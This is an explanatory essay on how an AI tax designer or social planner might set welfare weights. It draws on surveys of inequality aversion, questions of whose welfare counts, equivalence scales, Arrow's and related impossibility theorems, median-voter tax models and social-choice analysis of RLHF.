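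The result can also depend on how a designer takes the average. Suppose three people value the poorer person's dollar at 1, 1.5 and 5 times the richer person's. The average is 2.5, so the leaky transfer goes ahead. If the designer instead averages the value of the richer person's dollar relative to the poorer person's, the same opinions become 1, 0.67 and 0.2. Their average is 0.62, which makes the poorer person's dollar worth only 1.61 times the richer person's, and the transfer is rejected.

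The median avoids this problem, since it is 1.5 either way. Layard and Oparina prefer it for ethical and political reasons. The choice matters in their data, where the mean inequality aversion is 0.62 and the median is 0.48. In the American experiment, the mean and median are almost identical.

If two people want γ to be 0.2 and 0.6, then 0.4 might be a fair compromise even though neither would have chosen it. It is harder to find a middle value between someone who considers what a family has left and someone who considers how much tax it has paid, because no γ expresses the second view. Putting that view directly into the weights can cause problems, as Sher's circles show.

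### From public opinion to an objective

Layard and Oparina accept that science can't answer the ethical question of how much inequality matters, but they think policymakers need to know what the public believes. A view isn't right just because most people hold it, but its popularity affects whether people will accept taxes based on it. People who are forced to pay those taxes also have some claim to be governed by values they share.

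There is little evidence that the public would accept taxes based on its own weights. Capozza and Srinivasan report that participants' weights predict support for redistribution as accurately as party affiliation does, but the correlation has a magnitude of 0.37, so the weights account for only about 14 percent of the variation in support. They also explain 8 percent of the gap between the parties. Acceptance depends on other things too. *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* (Dolan, 2025) describes research finding that Americans favour redistribution when its costs are hidden or fall on a wealthy few. An AI system that raised tax rates on middle incomes could therefore lose support even if its weights matched public opinion exactly.

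Participants often misjudged how much tax people pay, how many people have low incomes and how easily poor children get ahead, but these errors don't appear to have affected their weights. Beliefs about the economy may be a bigger problem, because the weights partly reflected whether participants thought that taxing high earners hurts the economy, although the experiment was meant to exclude such concerns. If someone gives the rich a higher weight for that reason, and the designer then makes its own allowance for how taxes affect earnings, the designer counts the same harm twice.

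Self-interest changed the answers. When participants could themselves be one of the two people, γ rose from 0.07 to 0.46, probably because most had modest incomes and would have been the poorer person. Even impartial participants gave more weight to people with incomes like their own. In the British survey, respondents who rated their own lives 10 out of 10 had an inequality aversion of 0.14, compared with more than 0.5 among the least satisfied.

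Researchers can keep out some prejudice by showing participants only people's incomes, so participants can't favour their own race or religion. But deciding which facts people may consider is an ethical choice. Many people would want a tax designer to consider disability, but few would want it to tax big spenders more because a fifth of the public admires frugality. The designer can't work out from the survey answers alone which of these views to act on.

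Manski suggests another use for public opinion. In his view, economists should write social welfare functions that reflect the full variety of people's preferences, including their preferences about how society treats others. A person's dislike of inequality would then count as part of their own well-being, instead of setting the weights for everyone. The designer would still need weights to combine these preferences.

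A designer that trusted the survey answers should still be careful about how far it moved taxes. Capozza and Srinivasan measured weights for small, one-time transfers at today's incomes, and they acknowledge that people who approve of a small transfer might object to equalizing incomes. A designer that raised average marginal rates by 13 to 25 points would be relying on the formula to predict people's views in a quite different society. A government could instead make part of the change and then repeat the survey. If the formula is right, γ should stay about the same. A fall toward zero would mean that people are close to having as much redistribution as they want.

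## Whose welfare should the objective count?

A social welfare function adds up the well-being of a set of people, and someone has to decide who is in that set before choosing the weights. Economists say that the people included have standing, which *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis* (Zerbe, 2018) compares with the legal right to bring a case to court. Leaving someone out is equivalent to giving them a welfare weight of zero. The planner then has no reason to help that person and an incentive to collect as much tax from them as possible.

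### A transfer that depends on the list

With an inequality aversion of 0.5, the leaky transfer from the first section was worth making, because each dollar taken from the richer person brought a benefit worth $1.34. Suppose a government sets up a large programme of such transfers, and 30 percent of the recipients are recent immigrants.

| Who counts | Value of the benefit | Value of the cost | Verdict |
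|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $1.34 | $1.00 | Approve |
| Everyone except recent immigrants, who are 30% of recipients | $0.94 | $1.00 | Reject |
| The same, but recent immigrants are also 40% of payers | $0.94 | $0.60 | Approve |

The second verdict changes if the immigrants' gains count for even 15 percent as much as other people's. It also changes if inequality aversion is one, since the benefit to the other recipients alone is then worth $2.10. In the last row the programme passes again, but only because the objective counts the immigrants' taxes as revenue and ignores what the immigrants lose by paying them.

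### Residents, citizens and people who move

*Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) finds that most government agencies give only permissive or vague guidance on standing, meaning whose costs and benefits count. It asks, for example, whether undocumented residents should have standing. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* is clearer. It defines social value as value to UK residents, which includes a Polish nurse living in Leeds but not a British pensioner living in Spain.

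*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes US guidance from 2023 that let agencies count some effects on non-citizens living abroad. One peer reviewer of the draft, in *Advice on Guidance*, wanted the main analysis to cover only US citizens and residents. The government revoked the guidance in 2025 and, as Hammitt notes, went back to the 2003 version.

Deciding whose welfare to count is hardest when people can move in response to taxes. In *Shall we Keep the Highly Skilled at Home?*, Simula and Trannoy (2011) compare three objectives for a country whose high earners can leave for a neighbour with no redistribution. The government might count all its citizens and insist on keeping them all at home, on the mercantilist view that people are the source of a country's wealth. It might count all its citizens wherever they live, because they have the right to vote on its taxes. Or it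 might count only residents, because they pay the taxes.

Under the last two objectives, the government may do better to let some high earners emigrate. Keeping them requires low taxes at the top, which give people who earn a little less a reason to raise their earnings to qualify for the same treatment. But under maximin, Simula and Trannoy find that in many relevant cases the government should cut top marginal rates to keep everyone in the country.

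Simula and Trannoy's residents-only objective is an average, so admitting a poorer person can lower it even if nobody loses. Suppose ten residents earn $50,000 on average, and an eleventh person arrives who earned $5,000 abroad and now earns $20,000. Average income falls to about $47,300. A designer maximizing this average would have a reason to keep the newcomer out. It could also raise the average by making life so hard for poor residents that they left. Simula and Trannoy avoid this problem by assuming that less skilled people can't move, but a real government couldn't assume that.

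In *What is the Optimal Immigration Policy?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019) study which immigration policy is best when the objective counts only natives' welfare. If the government can tax immigrants separately, the best policy has no immigration quotas. Immigrants receive no transfers and pay the extra cost of the public services they use, with some adjustment if their arrival changes natives' relative wages. If the law requires the same taxes and transfers for everyone, the best policy bans low-skilled immigration, because each low-skilled immigrant is one more person to support.

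Guerreiro and colleagues admit that giving immigrants no weight may be extreme, and the ban depends on that assumption. Suppose a migrant would gain $20,000 a year by moving and would cost natives $500. The natives-only objective rules out the move, but any weight above 2.5 percent on the migrant's gain would reverse the decision.

### Weights across borders

In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002) applied optimal tax theory to 118 countries with about 93 percent of the world's people. They first let each country choose its own best flat tax and divide the revenue equally among its residents. They then replaced these systems with a single world tax, chosen by giving everyone's welfare the same weight wherever they lived.

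The world tax had a marginal rate of 62 percent and paid everyone $3,112 a year, more than the average income in 73 of the countries. It cut the Gini index of world consumption from 0.69 to 0.25. The average American sent $16,432 abroad, and people in the poorest countries received more than $2,600 each. Average hours worked across the world fell by more than half, partly because the model assumes that people respond strongly to taxes.

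The US gave $33 per American in foreign aid in 1998. Kopczuk and colleagues applied the inverse method from an earlier section across borders, asking what weight on foreigners' welfare would make so little aid the right amount. At the best level of aid, the last dollar sent abroad must be worth as much as a dollar spent at home. In their main simulation, if Indians counted equally and no aid were wasted, a dollar of aid to India would be worth nearly 290 times as much as a dollar spent at home. For the actual level of aid to be right, the objective has to multiply Indians' welfare by about 0.0035. The multiplier is 0.0005 for Ethiopia and averages 0.16 across foreigners.

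These multipliers reflect both how much the United States cares about foreigners and how much of its aid it expects to reach them. If only 5 percent of aid to Ethiopia arrived, the weight on Ethiopians would be 0.01. Kopczuk and colleagues prefer to treat the multipliers as a measure of expected waste, but someone who valued Ethiopians equally would have to believe that 99.95 percent of the money never arrived, so some partiality toward Americans is surely part of the explanation.

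The figures also depend on the planner's aversion to inequality, here in utility rather than income. (The middle value is like an aversion of about 1.4 applied to consumption.)

| Inequality aversion | Multiplier for Poland | Multiplier for India |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0235 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0035 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |

Kopczuk and colleagues quote 0.32 and 0.19 for India when they discuss this sensitivity, but those figures apply after the world tax has made Indians much richer.

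Because aid is tiny everywhere, the multiplier mostly measures how poor a country is. A government that did not care about foreigners at all would produce almost the same numbers, so they are not evidence that Americans care seven times as much about Indians as about Ethiopians.

### Where to draw the line

Gayer and Viscusi, in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits*, cite recent work arguing that the principles of cost-benefit analysis can't settle who has standing, and that the answer depends on a society's ethical consensus, especially as expressed in its laws. This describes how governments decide whose welfare to count, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks the consensus is wrong.

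Many people believe that a government should put its own nation first, because citizens share institutions and pay for them together. Dobes, in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis*, finds a narrow version of this idea behind standard practice, that benefits should count only for those who pay through their taxes. A tax designer can't use that version, since some of the people who most need transfers pay no income tax. A better argument is that each government knows its own people best, so everyone will do well if every government looks after its own, but a simulation by Kopczuk and colleagues is strong evidence against this. When every country redistributed as it thought best, the world Gini index was only slightly lower than with no taxes (0.689 compared with 0.695), because the poorest people live in countries with few rich people to tax.

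Cosmopolitans count everyone equally. Anyone who thinks taxes should make up for being born to poor parents has to explain why being born in a poor country is different. But few voters would accept the bill of $16,432 each that equal weights would require. A small weight on foreigners could be a compromise, though even that may require more aid than governments now give. If Indians counted for 1 percent as much as Americans, the 1998 level of aid would be too low unless about two-thirds of it was wasted.

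On another view, everyone whom a government forces to obey its laws has standing. The state can punish an undocumented cleaner for evading tax, so it owes her a justification for the tax even though she isn't a citizen. This is a good reason to count resident non-citizens fully. But border guards also use force against people trying to enter. If would-be migrants don't have standing too, a government can escape its duties to people by keeping them out.

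Some people would count everyone whom a policy affects, including a worker abroad who loses her job when a tax cut draws her employer away. If the objective adds up people's welfare, this amounts to cosmopolitanism, which counts everyone in the world, because people whom no available policy affects add the same amount to every policy's score. For the same reason, a designer that can't influence migration, aid or foreign economies would recommend the same domestic taxes whether or not the objective counted foreigners.

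### People missing from the data

In practice, the list of people whose welfare an AI tax designer counts often comes from a data set. In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, the tax rebates and the welfare score cover only the workers, whom the researchers modelled on a survey of US residents. The eleven published worker biographies include a retired school principal but no child, unemployed person or full-time carer. A worker with three children gets the same rebate as a worker with none. Children have a weight of zero in the simulation, although nobody argued that they should.

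Real data have gaps too. Tax records omit people who file no return, and household surveys usually miss people who sleep on the street. Statisticians can make each poor respondent count for more, but that doesn't help a group with no respondents. These gaps matter most under the most egalitarian objectives. If the poorest person in the data has $12,000 a year and a homeless woman missing from it has $2,000, maximin would give her absolute priority if she were included.

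Data sets don't include future generations. The simulated governments in the AI Economist and the LLM Economist return each year's revenue at once, so they can't leave debts to people not yet born. Real governments can leave such debts, and they have to decide how much later costs matter. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends discounting costs and benefits by 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years and by less after that. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) reviewed that rate.

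At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, £1 in 30 years counts for 36p today. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and utility is logarithmic, future people's greater wealth would justify counting it at 55p. Some of the gap between 55p and 36p may allow for the chance that the benefits never arrive. The rest gives people less weight because they live later, which is much harder to defend.

### Persons, households and equivalence scales

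People who live together share housing and bills, so two people can live on less than twice what one needs. Statisticians therefore divide a household's income by a number, called an equivalence scale, to compare it with a single adult's income. One common scale is the square root of the number of people in the household. Another, the modified OECD scale, adds 1 for the first adult, 0.5 for each further adult and 0.3 for each young child. The table shows the difference this makes when the poverty line for a single adult is $15,000.

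| Household | Income | Square-root scale | Modified OECD scale | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Lone parent, one young child | $20,000 | $14,100 (poor) | $15,400 | $10,000 (poor) |
| Couple, three young children | $34,000 | $15,200 | $14,200 (poor) | $6,800 (poor) |
| People in poverty | | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

With no adjustment, nobody in the table is poor. Under the square-root and OECD scales, one of the three households is poor, but not the same one. A designer that minimized poverty would help the lone parent under the square-root scale and the couple under the OECD scale.

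A designer that uses welfare weights also has to choose between counting people and counting households. Suppose a household has n members, an income of Y and an equivalence scale of s. Each member has a standard of living of Y/s, and an extra dollar raises it by 1/s. If every member counts, the isoelastic formula gives the household's dollar a weight, before rescaling, of

(n / s) × (Y / s)^(−γ)

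When γ is one, the equivalence scale drops out and this reduces to n/Y. The couple's dollar is then worth 2.35 times the single adult's. If the designer instead counts each household once, n drops out too, and the couple's dollar is worth only 0.47 times the single adult's. Researchers who simulate a household as a single agent may make this choice without saying so.

The scale does matter at other values of γ. A larger s means the family is worse off, but also that each extra dollar helps it less. The first effect is stronger when γ is above one, so a larger s raises the family's weight, but when γ is below one, as in the American survey of transfers between strangers, a larger s lowers it.

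### Years, lifetimes and ages

Suppose a law student earns $20,000 this year and $80,000 next year, while a clerk earns $50,000 in both. With an inequality aversion of one and annual incomes, an extra dollar for the student counts 2.5 times as much as one for the clerk this year, and about 0.6 times as much next year. They earn the same over the two years, so an objective based on lifetime income would give them equal weights. Equal weights are reasonable if the student can borrow against her future salary. If she can't, she has to live on $20,000 this year. Lifetime income also requires a forecast, which is least reliable for the young.

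Hammitt argues that among people with the same income, weights are likely to be smaller for the old. One reason is that they have fewer years left in which to spend. Of two people with no pension and $200,000 each in savings, one who expects to live 20 more years can spend $10,000 a year, and one who expects to live five can spend $40,000. If yearly utility is logarithmic and savings earn no interest, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to the person expecting 20 more years. Older people are also less likely to be supporting children, and poor health can limit what they enjoy buying. Medical bills that insurance doesn't cover have the opposite effect, because they make an extra dollar more valuable.

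Hammitt adds a fairness argument, known as fair innings, that older people have a weaker claim to life-saving help because they have already lived longer. Adler and colleagues surveyed 2,000 French residents about choosing between a younger and an older patient who would gain the same extra years of life from a treatment. About half would treat the younger patient, a third would give the two equal priority, and a fifth would treat the older one. These answers are about medical treatment, and someone who would save the younger patient might not want the older one to live on less money.

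## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A planner who already has welfare weights uses them to combine people's well-being into one ranking of tax schedules. A government that asks the public for the weights has to combine people's opinions about what is fair. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a certain kind of collective ranking is impossible. Combining well-being is still possible with information that Arrow left out, and how well opinions can be combined depends on what people disagree about, although people often cite his theorem as an obstacle to both tasks.

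### Three voters and a dollar

Suppose Ida, Jon and Kay divide a dollar of tax revenue by majority vote, and each wants as much of it as possible.

| Division | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60¢ | 30¢ | 10¢ |
| Y | 10¢ | 60¢ | 30¢ |
| Z | 30¢ | 10¢ | 60¢ |

Jon and Kay prefer Y to X, Ida and Kay prefer Z to Y, and Ida and Jon prefer X to Z, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. An equal split would beat X, Y and Z, but it would lose to a division that gave Ida and Jon 50 cents each. Every division loses to another, because somebody always has money that the other two could take and share.

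A social welfare function avoids the circle. The isoelastic formula ranks X, Y and Z as equally good because they contain the same three amounts. With any inequality aversion above zero, it ranks the equal split first.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn people's individual rankings into a social ranking. If the options are tax schedules, his conditions are as follows:

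1. The procedure works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one schedule to another, the social ranking agrees.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the social ranking always follows.
5. The social ranking of two schedules depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more schedules, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, fails the fifth. Suppose three of five voters prefer schedule A to schedule B, so A wins. Someone then proposes B′, a slightly more wasteful copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets six points and B gets seven. B now wins, although nobody has changed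 how they rank A against B.

The first condition is stronger than necessary in the dollar example. Arrow accepted that if everyone cares only about their own consumption, a procedure needs to handle only rankings of that kind. Because Ida, Jon and Kay each care only about their own share, only one set of rankings is possible, and a procedure that ranks divisions by the smallest share then meets all the other conditions. So the circle in the example results from majority voting rather than from Arrow's theorem.

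### Why the conditions leave no room for weights

Arrow's procedures use only people's rankings, not the strength of their preferences, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this limitation with two transfers from Peter to Paul. In the first, Peter is rich and Paul is desperately poor, and in the second their fortunes are reversed. Paul favours both transfers and Peter opposes both, so the rankings are identical. Welfare weights that fall with income would favour only the first transfer, but a procedure that uses only rankings can't distinguish the two cases.

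The fifth condition alone would allow a procedure to consider who is rich, as a fact separate from anyone's preferences. However, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that only utilities can affect the ranking if the procedure must also handle every possible set of utilities and follow a slightly stronger version of the third condition. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes conditions like these as ways of making information "inadmissible".

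### Sen's way out

Amartya Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function and asked which comparisons of utility between people would make an acceptable social ranking possible. Suppose a poor person has a utility of 2 under a low tax and 5 under a high tax, while a rich person has 9 under the low tax and 8 under the high tax. If these utilities are comparable between people, the high tax has both the larger sum (13 against 11) and the higher minimum (5 against 2).

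Now suppose the planner can make fewer comparisons between people's welfare. Each row of the table changes the numbers without changing anything the planner knows. A rule is usable only if it still favours the high tax after each change.

| What the planner can compare between people | Change to the numbers | Poor person (low tax, high tax) | Rich person (low tax, high tax) | Larger sum | Higher minimum |
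|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiply the rich person's by 10, then subtract 89 | 2, 5 | 1, −9 | Low tax | Low tax |
| Levels of well-being | Cube all of them | 8, 125 | 729, 512 | Low tax | High tax |
| Gains and losses | Subtract 8 from the rich person's | 2, 5 | 1, 0 | High tax | Low tax |

In the first row, utility is cardinal, so the planner can compare the sizes of one person's gains with each other but not with anyone else's. Sen found that this extra information doesn't help. When a planner compares two schedules, the fifth condition allows only two numbers per person. Changing the unit and the zero can turn those numbers into any other two in the same order, so only the order carries information. The planner is left with each person's ranking, and Arrow's theorem again implies a dictator.

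If the planner can compare levels, maximin becomes available. d'Aspremont and Gevers also require the ranking to treat people alike whatever their names and to ignore anyone who is equally well off under every option, which leaves exactly two rules. One is leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. The other, its mirror image, gives priority to the best-off. Excluding this second rule requires a separate ethical axiom, so the ability to compare levels doesn't by itself favour the worst-off.

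If the planner can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels of utility, the only rule that treats people alike and meets the other conditions is the utilitarian sum. The requirement to treat people alike makes the utility weights equal. To get welfare weights, the planner still has to know how much a dollar adds to each person's utility, a comparison that Hammitt thinks no choice can reveal.

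Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, doubts that ethics depends on measurement as closely as these results suggest. Doubling everyone's utility numbers could mean that the unit has halved, or that everyone is really twice as well off. The standard approach requires the same ranking in both cases, although only the first is a mere change of unit. Nebel thinks that ranking options the same way in both cases counts in a theory's favor, but that a reasonable theory need not do so. A planner might therefore use an objective that becomes less averse to inequality as everyone's well-being rises, even if it fails the standard requirement.

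### Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Broome used to defend measuring well-being through choices about risk, shows that under certain conditions the social objective must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

In the example above, the high tax raises the poor person's utility by 3 and lowers the rich person's by 1. The high tax gives the larger weighted sum if the weights are equal, but the low tax does if the rich person has four times the poor person's weight, and both weightings meet Harsanyi's conditions.

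Equal weights have no fixed meaning, because preferences about risk don't determine the unit of each person's utility. Multiplying the rich person's utilities by ten and dividing that person's weight by ten gives the same objective. In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi considered what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society and would take on that person's tastes. The chooser would still have to judge how much better it is to be one person than another.

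### Does any choice of weights become arbitrary?

Some people conclude from Arrow's theorem that every choice of weights is as good as any other. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) argues that economists came to see the theorem as a disturbing paradox because they unreflectively used logical positivism, a philosophy that dismissed claims nobody could verify. Pearce thinks the same philosophy led Arrow to impose the fifth condition on ethical judgements, where it doesn't belong.

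The theorem shows that rankings alone contain too little information. A nurse who knows only that every patient wants to be seen first can't put them in a sensible order. Some orders are still much better than others, but to find one she needs to know how ill the patients are. Choosing the weights likewise requires judgements about well-being and fairness, which people can support with reasons or get wrong. Some choices also fail on logical grounds, as Sher's circles show for libertarian weights.

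People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on exact weights. The high tax in the example is better whenever the rich person's utility weight is less than three times the poor person's. Someone who weights them equally and someone who gives the rich person a tenth of the poor person's weight would both choose it. This helps less when a designer has to pick one schedule from thousands, because inequality aversions of one and two lead to different tax rates. Reasonable people could defend either rate, but the theorems don't imply that a rate of zero is equally defensible.

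### Combining opinions about inequality

Suppose five people must choose one value of γ, and their favourites are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2. If their preferences are single-peaked, as in the vote on a sufficiency threshold described earlier, the median, 0.5, beats every other value in a majority vote, because at least three people prefer it to any lower value and at least three prefer it to any higher one. Duncan Black proved the general result for single-peaked preferences in 1948.

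The median also discourages exaggeration. The person who wants γ to be 2 can't raise the median by asking for 8. If the government used the average instead, honest votes would give 0.78, but that person could raise it to 2 by asking for 8.1.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a designer can add fixed "phantom" votes to the median without giving anyone a reason to lie. Two phantom votes for zero would lower the result from 0.5 to 0.3, so the designer's choice of phantoms affects redistribution.

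With two or more dimensions, the median usually loses this stability. Suppose three people have to choose both γ and α, which sets how much credit people get for paying tax in Saez and Stantcheva's mixed weights. Ida wants γ = 1 and α = 0, Jon wants γ = 2 and α = 0, and Kay wants γ = 1 and α = 1. Each prefers packages that are closer to their favourite in straight-line distance.

| Package | γ | α | Distance for Ida | Distance for Jon | Distance for Kay |
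|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| R | 1.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.08 |

A majority prefers Q to P (Jon and Kay), R to Q (Ida and Jon), and P to R (Ida and Kay). If the group votes on two packages and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome. Separate votes on γ and α would give P, the median on each question, although a majority prefers Q to P. Actual elections over tax rates raise further problems because voters also care about their own tax bills.

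### Why people might not report their real views

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the incentive to misreport is hard to remove. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner and accepts every possible ranking. If nobody can ever gain by lying under such a rule, it either follows one fixed person or only ever chooses between two options. The theorem does not apply to the median of γ, because that method is restricted to single-peaked preferences and so does not accept every ranking.

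The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a voter can manipulate the Borda count. Three voters rank four options, with four points for first place, down to one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, A wins by 10 points to 9. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had designed the scheme for honest people.

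An AI tax designer that learned weights from people's reports would give them the same incentives to misreport. Someone who thinks γ should be 0.5 could report 2 to offset a neighbour who reports zero. Even a rule that removed any gain from lying would only get people to report what they want, which may differ from what they think is fair. A high earner who believes 0.5 is fair but wants a lower tax bill could report zero and still be honest in the technical sense. The weights would then reflect people's interests but be presented as reflecting their opinions about fairness.

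### AI systems trained on human preferences

Developers of language models face similar problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human labelers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers train the language model to get high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when labelers disagree, this process determines whose preferences prevail. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would.

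It therefore shares the Borda count's sensitivity to near copies, like B′ in the tax example. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many versions the labelers saw. Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently. A model that computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every labeler prefers the second. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method.

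Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. Suppose 60 percent of taxpayers would gain $100 from a reform and 40 percent would lose $1,000. If everyone votes in their own interest, 60 percent favour the reform, just as they would if the losses were also $100. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which option is best under a more egalitarian objective. Two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions, because they show how preferences vary from one person to another.

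Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labelers who misreport their preferences to influence the model. In the worst case, one labeler could make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by faking a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about. They also use Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to show that any method that never rewards lying can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labelers, which is 1 percent with 100 labelers.

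The proposed remedy takes the median of the labelers' estimated preferences on each feature, which leaves them only a small incentive to lie if there is enough data. But it assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, which a tax designer can't do because larger transfers require more revenue.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules that nobody can manipulate when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One such rule holds a separate vote on every question. Another, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked.

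Ordinary training on pooled comparisons also becomes impossible to manipulate if labelers always pick the answer they prefer and users ask the same mix of questions as in training, because a labeler who can only pick a side can't exaggerate. But a planner who wants to maximize a sum of utilities needs to know how strongly people feel, and these rules discard that information. The rules can therefore do very badly when a few people care intensely about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. That pattern didn't arise in the real choices Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, and they found that random dictatorship lost only a limited share of welfare.

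Their framework also shows that pooled training already gives people weights. If the same people label every kind of question, each person's influence is proportional to the number of labels they supply, whether or not the developer intended this.

Safeguards can change the weights too. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare has the same effect as raising the weights of the people who would otherwise fall below it. If two people with logarithmic utility share $100 and their utility weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the best division is $70 and $30. If the second person must get at least $40, the best division becomes $60 and $40, as if that person's weight had risen from 0.3 to about 0.47 while the first person's stayed at 0.7. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should choose the weights and the minimum.

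## Can people vote on how progressive taxes should be?

A majority vote can settle a single number such as γ if people vote for the value they think is fair. In an election over taxes, voters also know what each proposal would cost them. Economists usually study these elections by assuming that people care only about their own well-being. They start with the simplest system, a flat tax with equal payments to everyone.

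### The median voter's tax rate

Thomas Romer showed in 1975 that voters' preferences over a flat tax rate are single-peaked only under restrictive assumptions. Kevin Roberts showed in 1977 that the voter with the median income decides the outcome even when preferences aren't single-peaked, as long as changing the tax never changes the order of people's incomes. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) built on this result to explain why governments had grown.

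Suppose the tax rate is 40 percent, mean income is $60,000, median income is $45,000 and the elasticity is 0.25. Raising the rate by one point costs the median voter $450. If nobody's earnings changed, the increase would bring in $600 per person. But average earnings fall by about $250 in response, and the government loses 40 percent of that, or $100. The equal payment therefore rises by $500, and the median voter gains $50.

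A voter with income y wants the rate to rise until the extra tax she pays equals the increase in the equal payment. If ȳ is mean income and t is the tax rate, this happens when

y = ȳ − t × e × ȳ / (1 − t)

which gives

t = (1 − y/ȳ) / (1 − y/ȳ + e)

For the median voter, y/ȳ is 0.75, so her preferred rate is 50 percent.

| Voter's income | Preferred rate if e = 0.25 | Preferred rate if e = 0.5 |
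|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | 67% |
| $30,000 | 67% | 50% |
| $45,000 (median) | 50% | 33% |
| $54,000 | 29% | 17% |
| $60,000 or more | 0% | 0% |

With the lower elasticity, everyone poorer than the median voter wants a rate above 50 percent and everyone richer wants a lower one, so no other rate can beat 50 percent in a majority vote. Meltzer and Richard point out that almost everyone still prefers a different rate, which may be why a tax can last for years while most people complain about it.

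If the rich get richer and mean income rises to $75,000 while the median stays the same, the winning rate rises to 62 percent. Giving poorer people the vote also raises it, because the deciding voter then has a lower income. Meltzer and Richard used both effects to explain the growth of government.

### The weights behind a majority

The median voter's formula is the flat-tax formula from the first section, with y/ȳ in place of the average weight ḡ. Majority rule therefore leads to the tax that a planner would choose if they gave all the weight to the median voter.

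The next table compares her choice with those of planners who apply the isoelastic formula to pre-tax earnings. It uses an elasticity of 0.25 and a lognormal income distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the same mean and median as before.

| Who chooses | ḡ | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with γ = 0.3 | 0.84 | 39% |
| Median voter | 0.75 | 50% |
| Planner with γ = 0.6 | 0.71 | 54% |
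| Planner with γ = 1 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Maximin planner | 0 | 80% |

With lognormal incomes, the median voter wants the same tax as a planner whose γ is 0.5, whatever the elasticity or the gap between mean and median income. That value is within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that Capozza and Srinivasan inferred from Americans' choices about strangers. So selfish voters can produce a fairly egalitarian tax, because most people earn less than the mean.

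The agreement does not always hold when inequality changes among the poor. Suppose five people earn $10,000, $30,000, $45,000, $65,000 and $150,000. The mean and median are as before, so a majority chooses 50 percent, while a planner with γ = 1 chooses 68 percent. If the poorest person's earnings fall to $5,000 and the next person's rise to $35,000, the planner raises the rate to 74 percent, but the majority still chooses 50 percent. Hsu and Yang, in *Political Economy and the Social Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, find that the ratio of mean to median income can help judge whether a majority redistributes too much or too little, but that ratio is the same before and after this change.

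### Does inequality lead to more redistribution?

Studies often reject the prediction that more unequal countries redistribute more, as Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) note in *Inequality and the Size of Government*. Meltzer and Richard found support for it in their own 1983 test, but *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* found little support in data on US states from 1979 to 1991.

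One possible reason is that poor people vote less. If the deciding voter earns $54,000 rather than $45,000, the winning rate in the example falls from 50 to 29 percent. However, *Towards politically feasible and welfare-improving tax reforms* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl, 2020) found that in US tax data, allowing for turnout raises the median income, but adding people who file no tax return lowers it by about as much.

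The economists Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok suggested that people with below-average incomes may oppose high taxes because they expect to earn more later. This explanation is less convincing for very unequal countries, where people tend to have less chance of moving up, though voters may not know their chances are lower.

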